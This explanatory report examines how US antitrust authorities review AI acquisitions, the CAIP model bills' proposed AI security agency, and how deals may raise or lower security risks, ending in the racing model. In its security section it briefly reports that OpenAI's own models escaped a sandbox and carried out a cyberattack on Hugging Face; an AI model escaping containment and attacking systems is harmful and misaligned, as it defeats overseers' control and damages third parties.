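# Antitrust review of AI acquisitions and the weight given to an AI security agency's recommendation

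## How is the purchase of an AI company reviewed in the United States today?

Merger control is the branch of antitrust law under which a government examines, and sometimes stops, the purchase of one company by another. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ) share this work. They have no separate procedure for AI, so the purchase of an AI company goes through the general review process. Some proposals for regulating advanced AI would change this by having the FTC and DOJ give "substantial weight" to the recommendation of an AI security agency, a public body that assesses severe risks from advanced AI. How much such a recommendation could achieve depends on how the review works.

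### The test and who enforces it

The central provision, Section 7 of the Clayton Act, forbids any acquisition of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. The word "may" lets the government act on a forecast, but in court it has to show a "reasonable probability" of harm to competition. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a handbook for lawyers, places this standard above a mere possibility and below certainty. The harm must occur in a particular market, meaning a set of products that customers treat as close substitutes, in the area where those customers would look for them. It is unclear where to draw that boundary for AI, for example whether a coding assistant and a general chatbot count as the same product.

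A merger between rivals may raise prices, or leave so few firms that the rest coordinate instead of competing. A company that buys its supplier may cut competitors off from the input, or learn their secrets from the supplier's files. The merging companies can argue that the deal brings savings or better products, but they must show that the gain is verifiable and that only the merger would produce it, and courts have not routinely accepted this defence. Safety counts as neither a harm nor a benefit in this analysis. The authorities have historically left out non-competition concerns, according to Chambers, although officials have suggested exceptions, such as privacy under Biden and political censorship under Trump.

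The FTC and DOJ divide cases between them by expertise. Neither has a settled claim to digital platforms, so either could review an AI deal. State attorneys general can also sue under the Clayton Act, and so can private parties such as customers and competitors, though they rarely do. In Paramount Skydance's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, DOJ closed its investigation in June 2026 without a challenge, 12 states sued in July and settled in September, and a group of consumers is still pressing its own Clayton Act claims although the deal closed on October 6 (Skadden, *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda*, 2026). If Congress required only the FTC and DOJ to weigh an AI security agency's advice, states and private plaintiffs would remain free to ignore it.

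### From notification to outcome

Most reviews begin with a filing. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires the parties to a large deal to notify both authorities and wait before closing. Since February 2026 this has applied to deals worth more than $133.9 million. For deals up to $535.5 million, one side must also have at least $267.8 million in annual sales or total assets, and the other at least $26.8 million. If the target manufactures nothing, only its assets count, unless its sales reach the larger figure. This matters for AI start-ups, which can be worth a great deal while owning little. A technology giant could pay half a billion dollars for a software company with $20 million in assets and modest revenue without having to file. Above $535.5 million, the size of the parties no longer matters.

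The parties describe the deal, list their revenues by industry code and hand over the documents that their directors and officers used to judge the deal's effect on competition. The FTC introduced a much more demanding form in February 2025, but a federal court in Texas struck it down a year later, and the authorities returned to the previous form, which is nearly fifty years old. The government appealed, and National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers* reported in November that the appeal was on hold until December 31 while the authorities considered what to do next.

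The companies must then wait, normally for 30 days. If neither authority acts, the period expires and they may close the deal without receiving an approval. Closing too early risks a penalty of up to $54,540 a day. Companies may also withdraw the filing once and refile it without a new fee, which gives the reviewers another 30 days and the companies a better chance of avoiding a longer investigation. The great majority of deals go no further. *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026) reports 260 filings in that month, based on preliminary FTC data. By comparison, *DAMITT Q3 2026* (Dechert, 2026), a law firm's merger tracker, counted 13 significant investigations that ended in the first nine months of the year.

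If the reviewing authority has doubts, it issues a "second request" for documents, data and written answers before the 30 days end. The response typically runs to millions of pages. The request suspends the waiting period while the companies comply, which may take several months. A second waiting period then begins, usually of another 30 days, and the companies may agree to give the authority longer. In 2026, DOJ began offering a faster process in which companies first hand over the material on the points most likely to decide the matter. About five weeks later, DOJ tells them whether it will close the investigation, narrow it or continue it in full.

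Under this timetable, an AI security agency that wanted a closer look at a deal would have about a month to persuade the authority to issue a second request. If it succeeded, it would have much longer to make its case.

At the end of an investigation, the authority may drop the matter, sometimes with a published explanation, or it may settle or sue. The companies may also abandon the deal. Settlements require the companies to sell a business or accept limits on their conduct. DOJ takes the terms to a federal court, which can enter them as a consent decree after 60 days of public comment, while the FTC adopts its own order after 30 days. Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026) counted seven settlements among the nine significant investigations that ended in the first half of 2026, and no new suits. There were none until November 13, when the FTC and 13 states announced a suit to block a $3.5 billion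 merger of two veterinary suppliers, Covetrus and MWI.

Dechert put the average length of the year's 13 significant investigations at 10.1 months. For the first half alone, its average was 9.9 months, more than two months below the 2025 average. Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026), a separate count of second-request investigations, also found an average of 9.9 months for those whose outcome the authorities published. Dechert advises companies that want to keep the option of fighting in court to allow 16 to 22 months in all. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson has spoken of near-weekly model releases, and at that pace an AI developer may be selling quite different products by the time a judge rules than it was when the buyer agreed to purchase it.

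### The authorities have to prove their case

Neither the DOJ nor the FTC can veto a pending deal. Either agency must persuade a federal judge to grant a preliminary injunction to delay the closing, and the DOJ must also go to a federal judge to block the deal permanently. Congress gave the FTC a second route, an in-house procedure called Part 3. An administrative law judge hears the case and recommends a decision, the commissioners make the final one, and the companies may appeal to a federal court of appeals. WilmerHale's *The FTC's Henkel/A-Paint Challenge* (2026) describes how the FTC for years used both routes at once, seeking a preliminary injunction in federal court and a permanent ban through Part 3.

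The FTC has now stopped challenging mergers in its in-house court. In December 2025 it sued in federal court in New York for a permanent injunction to stop Henkel, which makes Loctite adhesives, from buying the rival brand Liquid Nails for $725 million. The judge granted the injunction on August 14, 2026, after a seven-day trial, and the FTC presented the win as a sign of its "new approach". According to ION Analytics' *FTC dropping administrative route likely to lengthen litigation, reopen ‘one agency’ question*, Ferguson's reasons for the change include the constitutional challenges that companies kept bringing against the in-house court. William Kovacic, a former FTC chairman, called the change "a serious mistake" because Congress designed the in-house procedure to use the agency's expertise. David Schwartz, a former FTC litigator, expects that a later administration could reverse it.

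The reach of a duty to give the AI security agency's recommendation "substantial weight" would depend on whether the case is heard in-house or in federal court. In the in-house procedure, the commissioners decide whether the merger is lawful, so the duty could affect the ruling itself. In federal court, it would affect their decision to sue and how they argue the case. The judge would not have to give the recommendation substantial weight unless the statute required it.

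The FTC may also lack the votes to sue. It currently has only two commissioners, both Republicans, whom the President may dismiss without cause. In July 2026 they disagreed about the quantum-computer developer IonQ's $1.8 billion purchase of SkyWater, which makes chips for such machines. Ferguson thought IonQ might withhold SkyWater's services from its rivals or see their confidential information. His colleague Mark Meador found the evidence insufficient. As Mondaq's *The FTC’s Decision To Close Its Investigation In IonQ/SkyWater* explains, the FTC cannot bring a challenge on a tied vote, so it ended the waiting period early and left the companies free to complete the deal.

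The authorities can still investigate and challenge a deal after the waiting period expires, even years after it closes. They can also challenge deals that were too small to report. The FTC sued Facebook (now Meta) in 2021 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC lost at trial in November 2025 because the judge found that it had not proved a monopoly, and it has appealed. Late cases are harder to win because the market has changed and the companies have already merged their staff and systems.

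### How the authorities measure concentration

To tell a worrying merger from a harmless one, judges and officials usually start with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of every company's market share in percent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. If two firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*.

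The FTC and DOJ explain how they use the index in their joint Merger Guidelines, issued in final form on December 18, 2023, which set lower thresholds than the previous edition. Under the guidelines, a merger is presumptively unlawful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and results in either an index above 1,800 or a combined share above 30 percent. The companies then have to rebut the presumption. In the Liquid Nails case, the FTC claimed that the merged firm would have more than 80 percent of the market for construction adhesives sold at retail, a share that alone contributes at least 6,400 points to the index. The judge found the deal presumptively illegal. Legal 500's *Global M&A Trends* (2026) notes that the judge relied heavily on the companies' own documents, in which each named the other as its main competitor.

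The 2023 merger guidelines came from the Biden administration, and Ferguson, Trump's appointee as FTC chairman, surprised some lawyers by keeping them. Axinn's *2023 Merger Guidelines Continue in Effect* quotes him as calling them "the framework for this agency's merger-review analysis". In January 2026, FTC lawyer Michael Franchak said they were helping the agency with AI mergers in particular, according to *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026). The guidelines don't bind courts, but judges often draw on them.

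The index rises sharply for some AI deals and little or not at all for others. Suppose that five developers of large models each had 20 percent of the market. The index would stand at 2,000, and a merger of any two would raise it by 800, far beyond the threshold. If one of them bought a start-up with 2 percent, the index would rise by only 80. Buying a laboratory with no product on sale would not raise it at all, because the laboratory has no market share. The index also stays the same when a chip maker buys a model developer, since the two sell different things. Such deals can still break the law, but the authority has to make its case from evidence about future rivalry or control of an input, without the help of a presumption. Ferguson seems to worry more about inputs. At a forum in August 2026 he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and, according to Broadband Breakfast's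 *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he saw greater danger in chips, power and construction.

### Deals that escape notification

Many of the best-known AI deals of recent years never went through the steps above because nobody formally bought a company. In an "acqui-hire" (or "reverse acqui-hire"), a large firm hires a start-up's founders and core engineers and pays to license its technology, while the start-up formally remains a separate company. In 2025, Google reportedly paid $2.4 billion for a licence from the coding start-up Windsurf and hired its chief executive, a co-founder and several researchers. National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust* lists similar arrangements between Microsoft and Inflection AI, Amazon and Adept, and Google and Character.AI. The largest is Nvidia's announced $20 billion arrangement with Groq, which specialises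 in running trained AI models.

The gap comes from the wording of the notification law, which covers acquisitions of voting securities, assets, and interests in unincorporated businesses such as partnerships. A job offer is none of these, and a non-exclusive licence, which leaves the owner free to license others, generally does not count either. According to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026), it is an open question whether the two together amount to buying "assets", and the answer may depend on the licence terms and on any sign that the parties chose the structure to avoid review.

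Minority stakes avoid the filing requirement less often. Even a small purchase of voting shares in a corporation can require a filing once its value passes the threshold, but holdings of up to 10 percent are exempt if the buyer keeps them purely as an investment. A stake in a partnership or limited liability company requires a filing only if it confers control, which usually means a right to half the profits. An investor can also buy convertible securities and file only when converting them into voting shares, by which time the competitor may already be gone.

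In January 2026 Ferguson said that the FTC had begun to examine whether particular acqui-hires were reportable or built to evade notification. He attributed part of their popularity to the previous administration's hostility to ordinary acquisitions. Meador pointed to research suggesting that incumbents can use hiring to neutralise young rivals. In February a group of senators asked the FTC and DOJ to investigate specific AI and chip deals. The two authorities took their most formal step in March, when they jointly issued the *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification*. They reported an "uptick" in unreported transactions that in practice remove a competitor, some of which leave the target "intact but not competitively viable", and asked whether to change the rules to catch acqui-hires and certain licences. Comments closed on May 26, and in mid-November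 lawyers were still watching for a proposed rule.

No enforcement had followed by the middle of the year. Goodwin takes this as a sign that the authorities may think a challenge under the present rules would be difficult without proof of deliberate avoidance. David Wong sees more room for a challenge in Section 7 itself. In a comment for the *Yale Law Journal*, he argues that a start-up's skilled staff are an economically significant asset, so hiring them away can be an acquisition even if the company stays independent. If a court agreed, the FTC or DOJ could challenge an acqui-hire that the companies did not have to report. The obvious objection is that companies do not own employees as they own patents or machines, and employees may leave when they like.

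The authorities already have a remedy when they can show that companies split one purchase into pieces. Edwards Lifesciences, a maker of heart devices, paid $115 million plus about $1.8 million in later payments for JC Medical, just under the $119.5 million filing threshold at the time, and committed to invest $25 million in the seller, Genesis MedTech. The government alleged that the investment was really part of the price. On November 3, 2026, a federal court entered a settlement under which the two companies pay $12 million, the largest penalty so far for a failure to file, though both deny breaking the law. The same theory would apply to an AI deal in which a side payment hides part of the price of shares or assets. It would not help against an acqui-hire whose parties disclose every dollar, because the question there is whether the money bought anything that the notification law covers.

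## What does the proposal say, and who put it forward?

The term "major security risks" comes from the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a model bill by the Center for AI Policy (CAIP). CAIP, a research and advocacy organisation in Washington, drafted it for members of Congress to adopt in whole or in part. The bill would create an agency to license the most capable AI systems, so it is the obvious place to look for a rule on how the FTC and DOJ should treat that agency's view of a merger.

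The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) announced its bill in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which lists six key provisions, none of them about mergers or antitrust law. *RTFB*, a section-by-section review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, doesn't mention a merger clause either. He passed over sections 18 to 20 as probable boilerplate, so they could contain a short instruction to the competition authorities. But neither account gives the wording of such a clause, and a shared phrase is too little evidence to credit CAIP with its details. The rule is better treated as a design that a legislator could add to CAIP's bill or another one.

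The drafter of such a clause has to decide which deals it covers. A clause limited to deals that companies must report before closing will miss most acqui-hires, while one that covers every transfer of a powerful model will reach deals that the FTC and DOJ might otherwise never hear about. The drafter also has to name the official who makes the recommendation and decide whether that official must comment on every covered deal or only on the worrying ones.

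The drafter must also set a deadline early enough for the security agency's advice to influence the decision on a second request. The recommendation would presumably depend on whether the deal creates or removes a major security risk, which is a different question from whether it lessens competition. If the FTC or DOJ disagrees with the recommendation, it might have to publish its reasons, consult the security agency again, or do nothing further, and the clause must specify which. If nothing further is required, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the advice had been given any weight.

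### The agency in the 2024 bill

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) put the text of the bill online in March 2024, a month before the formal announcement. In *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), CAIP presented the bill as the counterpart to one part of an action plan by Gladstone AI, a company that had consulted government offices, non-profits and AI laboratories.

The bill would create the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by an Administrator appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate. According to Mowshowitz, its senior officials could not own AI-related shares or have worked at a leading AI laboratory in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. These rules would make a merger recommendation more credible, since the official making it would have no stake in either company. They would also exclude many of the people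 who know best what a particular laboratory can do, and Mowshowitz worries that they are too harsh.

The agency's officials might sometimes disagree about a recommendation. Jules Robins, a reader whose comments Mowshowitz published, welcomed a provision that gives a second official legal standing to contest the Administrator's decisions as insufficiently cautious. That official seems to be the Deputy Administrator for Public Interest, whom Robins mentions elsewhere. If the official's role extended to mergers, the FTC or DOJ could receive a recommendation and a dissent from the same agency.

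The bill sorts AI systems into tiers according to how dangerous they might be. It initially defines the lower tiers by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the final training run, a measure of computing power that the agency can revise.

| Tier | Systems it covers | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern (Tier 1) | Systems unlikely to have capabilities that pose major security risks; at first, those below 10²⁴ FLOP | None |
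| Medium concern (Tier 2) | Systems with a small chance of acquiring such a capability; at first, those at or above 10²⁴ FLOP that do not belong in a higher tier | Register the training plan in advance and test every month |
| High concern (Tier 3) | Systems with at least one such capability, or at or very near the frontier of AI development | Obtain permits |
| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months | For the agency to set, for deployment, within 30 months |

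The definition of the medium tier suggests what CAIP means by a major security risk. Its examples are systems that might substantially speed up the development of biological weapons, cyberattacks or fully autonomous artificial agents. These dangers come from a model's abilities, which a change of owner does not by itself alter. A merger recommendation would therefore have to be based on other factors, such as how well the buyer guards the model or plans to use it.

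### What the permits would mean for acquisitions

A high-concern system needs separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. The hardware permit covers one particular collection of equipment, and the training permit covers one system with the features its developer declared in advance. The permit to hold weights covers one particular set of weights. The deployment permit covers the final version of a model and a specific set of users, and a company that substantially changes either must apply again.

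On this description, the agency would have some power over acquisitions even without a merger clause. If a large technology company bought a start-up and wanted to offer the start-up's model to its own customers, it would probably need a new deployment permit, because the set of users would have changed substantially. If it did an acqui-hire instead and received a copy of the weights with its licence, it would be a new holder and would presumably need its own weights permit. One criterion for that permit is that the applicant limits access to people with the proper permits.

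The permits could therefore catch some of the deals that escape premerger notification. They might do less about an ordinary purchase of shares, because the start-up would still be the same legal entity after the sale and could argue that its permits remained valid. The agency could settle this by requiring a new application when control changes.

Three human officials, whom the bill calls AI Judges, would decide each application. The agency would pick them at random and give them 60 days. A company that lost could appeal to a fixed board and then to the courts. The normal first waiting period for a merger is 30 days, so an agency that took 60 days to review a deal would give its view a month after the FTC or DOJ had to decide whether to issue a second request.

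The panel would score applications against criteria that the agency publishes and updates at least once a year. One factor is whether the applicant has the resources, abilities and reputation to carry out its safety plans. Mowshowitz fears that this could let officials exclude newcomers or companies they dislike. The factor would also favour large companies, which can usually show more resources. If the agency applied the same reasoning to mergers, it might recommend the sale of a struggling start-up to an established rival, which Section 7 could forbid in a concentrated market.

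The permits also put the burden on the developer, who must satisfy the agency before acting, whereas in a merger case the government carries the burden. A duty to give a recommendation substantial weight would leave the government's burden under Section 7 in place, unless the statute also changed what the government must prove.

The bill's other powers go much further than merger advice. A developer that trained a system after the agency had rejected its application would commit a felony, and Mowshowitz gives the prison terms for the bill's felonies as 10 to 25 years. In an emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, limit access to hardware or order a general moratorium. The President could declare such an emergency for up to a year, and a longer one would need Congress. The government could then stop a buyer from running a newly acquired model even if the FTC and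 DOJ had allowed the purchase, but only in response to an imminent major security risk.

### The narrower bill of 2025

CAIP released a second model bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, that April. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), the bill exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training or who build narrow systems with limited uses. Independent auditors would have to confirm that a developer had adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A new Frontier AI Administration would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. AI data centres would have to meet minimum standards for physical security, cybersecurity and customer checks.

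This announcement does not mention mergers either, so it gives no reason to think the 2025 bill has a merger clause. It describes a team of government experts who would track AI developments and supply intelligence to federal agencies, which could presumably include the FTC and DOJ. Those two agencies would then learn more about the technology behind a deal, but they would not receive a recommendation on it.

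If a merger clause borrowed the $1 billion threshold, it would have to specify whose training spending counts. Many start-ups that large developers want to buy spend far less than that, so a clause that applied only when the target passed the threshold would miss most purchases of small laboratories by large ones. If the clause applied whenever the buyer passed it, the agency would have to consider every purchase by the largest developers, including many with no bearing on safety.

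The Center for AI Policy concedes in *Model Legislation* (2025) that its bill is "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was discussing in mid-2025, though it also calls the bill something like the minimum needed to protect humanity. It invites congressional offices to work on small portions of the bill separately. A merger clause would be easy to separate in one respect, because it doesn't regulate any developer directly. But it needs an agency to make the recommendation, and the agency is the hardest part of the bill to pass.

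### Provisions that bear on deference

The 2024 bill gives courts several instructions that favour the new agency. Whether these would help the agency in a merger dispute depends on their wording, which Mowshowitz quotes at length.

Section 6(g) responds to the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court has struck down far-reaching rules when it doubted that Congress meant to give an agency such broad authority. The section states that Congress intends to delegate the power to reduce major security risks by any of the methods in the Act. Under the section, the agency is expected to develop "comparative expertise" in judging those risks, and the Act is to be interpreted broadly so that the agency has the flexibility it needs.

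If a merger clause were part of the same Act, the agency could cite this section to argue that the FTC should accept its judgement of how dangerous a deal is. The argument would be weaker on how to define a market or whether prices would rise, because the section does not describe the agency as an expert on those questions. It is also unclear whether a court could use an instruction to leave the agency flexible in its own work to decide how much weight the FTC must give the agency's advice.

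Section 6(i) restricts how courts may review rules that tighten a definition or scoring criterion for frontier AI. A court could weaken or set aside such a rule only on "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so would pose no major security risks, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. The company challenging the rule would have to meet this standard, which is higher than the usual one in civil cases, where a party must show that its claim is more likely true than not.

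A recommendation on a single merger is not a rule, so section 6(i) would not protect it. The section could still affect mergers indirectly. If a merger clause covered every deal involving a "high-concern" system and the agency later broadened its definition of that term, the clause would apply to more deals, and a company that objected would find it very hard to persuade a court to restore the old definition.

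Congress would also find it harder to restrain the agency. Important new federal rules normally wait 60 days while Congress considers whether to reject them. Under section 6(f), the agency could skip the wait if it thought this necessary to reduce a major security risk, though Congress could still reject the rule afterwards. The agency could also get around the ban on reissuing a rejected rule in substantially the same form if it changed one material threshold or consequence by at least 20 percent. Mowshowitz, who supports much of the bill, calls this provision "shenanigans" and wants it removed.

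Section 21, the severability clause, covers what happens if a court finds part of the Act unconstitutional. Courts usually strike out that part and keep the rest. Under section 21, they would keep the rest only as far as this did not work against the goal of reducing major security risks. If striking out the unconstitutional part would leave the Act ineffective, they would instead amend that part to reduce those risks as far as the Constitution permits. Mowshowitz thinks this is good law but accepts that American courts cannot rewrite statutes this way by default. If a court did so, a company that won a constitutional challenge to a merger clause could still face a modified version of it.

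### Supporters and critics

Critics attacked the bill as soon as it appeared. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that people would need the government's permission to speak or publish. Matt Mittelsteadt objected to the severability clause, which he read as an attempt to stop courts from striking the law down on constitutional grounds. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called it the most authoritarian technology bill he had read in his career and described section 6 as an attempt to avoid any check by Congress or the courts.

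Chilson took the argument further in *Reason* magazine, linking the bill to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have given large sums for work on AI risk. CAIP's executive director, Green-Lowe, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the bill exempts harmless systems such as weather models, spares open-source projects the application fees and directs regulators to apply safety rules fairly to open approaches. He also accused Chilson of exaggerating how long the emergency powers would last, saying six months when they would lapse after two without the President's approval.

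Mowshowitz judged the bill mostly favourably, calling it "forceful, flawed and thoughtful". He thought the threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP was too low and the liability rules possibly too severe, and he disliked leaving so many criteria for the agency to decide later. Robins was more enthusiastic, but warned that the scheme depends heavily on having top officials who embrace its purpose. Mowshowitz also asked an acquaintance who had done political work outside AI to read the bill without hearing his opinion. The acquaintance found it professionally drafted, but thought its most serious mistake was creating a new agency instead of using an existing one.

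None of the objections Mowshowitz reproduces concerns mergers, and Green-Lowe's letter does not mention them either. This is understandable, because a duty to weigh advice is mild compared with permits and prison terms. Duffield's complaint in particular is weaker against a merger rule, which would not require companies to get permission for a deal.

Chilson's worry about unaccountable officials applies more easily here. If the agency gave the FTC a secret warning about a deal and the companies then abandoned it, no court would test whether the warning was sound. Robins's point about top officials also matters, because the FTC could have to give substantial weight to the advice of an Administrator who cared little about safety.

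### Where federal law stands

Congress has passed neither of CAIP's bills. The federal government's nearest equivalent to an AI security agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a draft framework, known as GAAIA, that would have given CAISI a firmer legal basis. According to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint CAISI's director, and Congress would authorise $100 million a year. CAISI would write voluntary standards, test the most advanced systems, and run a programme in which private organisations audit developers.

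This is a much weaker body than the one CAIP proposed. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the draft includes no licensing and no federal veto over a model's release, and relies on private audits after training. The Cato Institute adds that all the provisions on CAISI would expire after three years. An agency like this could still give the FTC useful information, since its tests would show what a target company's model can do. But a competition authority could hardly make long-term plans around its advice, because the agency's legal basis might lapse before an investigation and trial ended.

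In July the two representatives turned to the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte sponsored. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in substantial later modifications, according to Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). That threshold is a hundred times the level at which CAIP's 2024 bill would have begun to impose duties.

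The FRONTIER Act gives much of the work to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the position rests on a single line in the definitions, which provides for the Secretary of Commerce to appoint the Under Secretary. The official would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and license the organisations that assess them. Neither task involves acquisitions. If Congress later added a merger role, the FTC and DOJ would be weighing advice from an official the Secretary had chosen. CAIP's 2024 bill, by contrast, would have required the Senate to confirm the agency's head.

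Some of the Act's other provisions could help the competition authorities even without such a role. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, describes a public register of large frontier developers that would show who ultimately owns them. The register could reveal stakes that never triggered a merger filing. A developer's spending on AI also counts towards whether the Act's stricter duties apply, so they would reach laboratories with modest revenue and very high costs. The post gives the example of Ilya Sutskever's start-up SSI, which it values at $32 billion. The size test for merger filings can miss start-ups of this kind.

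Separately, the Trump administration reportedly finalised a voluntary framework for developers of highly capable models in early August and chose not to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. The President had called for the framework in a June executive order. While it stays secret, outsiders cannot tell whether developers have promised to inform the government before they sell a laboratory or its models.

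Recent proposals in Congress that address both antitrust law and AI security deal with cooperation between companies. The June draft would have extended until 2035 a law that shields companies from antitrust enforcement when they share information about cyber threats. That month, Representative Latta of Ohio also offered *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about AI security risks in good faith or coordinate strategies to reduce them. A separate bill on antitrust law and sharing information about frontier-model risks, H.R. 9914, went to the House Judiciary Committee in July, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9914 (119th) Legislative Design*.

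Unlike a duty to give advice substantial weight, an exemption of this kind makes certain conduct lawful in advance, so the FTC and DOJ have no advice to weigh. Latta's amendment also would not cover mergers. Two rival laboratories could share what they knew about a dangerous capability and coordinate their response, but if they decided to merge for the same reason, Section 7 would still apply.

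## How could an acquisition raise or lower a security risk from AI?

If two rival laboratories merged to manage a dangerous capability together, the FTC or DOJ would review the merger's effect on competition, while an AI security agency would ask who could copy the laboratories' models afterwards and who would decide whether to release them.

DOJ's questions about the chip maker Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets, show how much antitrust and security inquiries differ. According to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report with two unnamed sources, officials have asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a basic distribution channel for AI, how Nvidia might use the platform to harm rivals, and who competes with Hugging Face. An AI security agency would probably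 begin with the cyberattack on Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI said its own AI models carried out the attack after escaping a sandbox, a closed testing environment (Fortune, 2026). The agency would want to know whether Hugging Face had fixed the weaknesses, how it checks uploaded files for malicious code, and which Nvidia employees could alter models uploaded by others.

Answering such questions requires test results, security audits, incident reports and sometimes secret intelligence about who is trying to steal the technology. A merger filing would contain little of this, and if the FTC and DOJ asked for more, they might lack the specialists to interpret it.

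### How a sale can raise the risk

The simplest danger is theft of a model's weights, which becomes more likely if the buyer protects them less well than the seller did. Even with a careful buyer, the weights are vulnerable during the handover, because staff of both companies may need access and copies may be on two networks at once.

Buyers new to AI are common. *Acquiring AI Companies* (Corrigan, Luong and Schoeberl, 2024) studied purchases of whole companies between 2014 and 2023 in which at least one side was American and at least one worked in AI. Purchases of AI companies by companies outside AI rose from 10 percent of these deals in 2014 to nearly 45 percent in 2023. Purchases of one AI company by another made up only 13 percent in 2023, so roughly three-quarters of the AI companies sold that year went to a buyer that the researchers did not class as an AI company. More than half of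 these outside buyers were in information technology, though, and presumably knew something about network security. Most of the start-ups sold probably had no model that a foreign intelligence service would want. The figures therefore don't measure how often security suffers.

A buyer may also drop the seller's safety precautions. Much of a laboratory's safety work depends on internal teams and voluntary promises, and the new owner can disband the teams or abandon the promises unless a contract or statute prevents it. Safety work can also suffer without any decision by the owner, because researchers who dislike the new management can leave.

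An acquisition can raise the risk by combining two things that were fairly harmless apart. A start-up may have a model that is good at finding flaws in software but only enough computing power to run a few copies. A buyer with large data centres could run thousands, or train a stronger successor. A competition authority might see little reason to look closely at such a deal, because it may not raise the concentration index.

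A sale can also make a widely used platform a more serious single point of failure, where one successful attack or bad decision affects everyone who depends on it. Nvidia's purchase of SchedMD in December 2025 raised a version of this worry. SchedMD's open-source software helps run supercomputers, including some relevant to national security, and AI specialists worried about their access to it. Nvidia has promised to keep the software open and supported. NDTV reports that DOJ has examined the purchase as part of its wider investigation of Nvidia.

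If the buyer is foreign, its government may be able to demand the technology or influence how the company uses it. Corrigan and colleagues counted 271 American AI companies sold to foreign firms over the decade, most often to buyers from Britain and Canada, both close allies. American firms bought 503 foreign AI companies. The British government has noted that one of these deals, Google's $650 million purchase of DeepMind in 2014, may have set back Britain's AI sector. It has since increased its scrutiny of deals relevant to national security. DeepMind's models may well have become more secure under Google, but Britain lost control of a leading laboratory.

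### How a sale can lower it

A small laboratory may have a valuable model and only a handful of security staff. A large buyer could move the model's weights to better-protected servers, limit and record who uses them, and pay for a team able to resist state-backed hackers. This helps only if the buyer quickly extends its protections to the laboratory. An agency that based a favourable recommendation on these improvements would need to see a plan with dates.

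A sale may also lower the security risk when a laboratory is running out of money. If nobody buys the whole company, its staff will scatter and its creditors may sell the weights to whoever pays most. The agency might then prefer an orderly sale, even to a rival.

The more ambitious argument is that acquisitions make everyone safer by reducing the number of developers racing one another.

### The racing argument

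*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the argument as a mathematical model. In it, *n* teams race to build the first AI, which is assumed to be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The larger μ is, the more capability affects who wins and the less a team gains by skimping on safety.

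A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The researchers look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, because either AI would succeed with probability *s* and the rival's success is worth *e* less. The gain from cutting safety is therefore ε*se*/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. The two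 balance when

*s* = μ/(*en*),

so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. If μ and *e* are both 1, five teams run an 80 percent risk of disaster, four run 75 percent and two run 50 percent.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risks. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins and chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, also capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The table gives the risk of disaster when enmity is 0.5, according to the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues.

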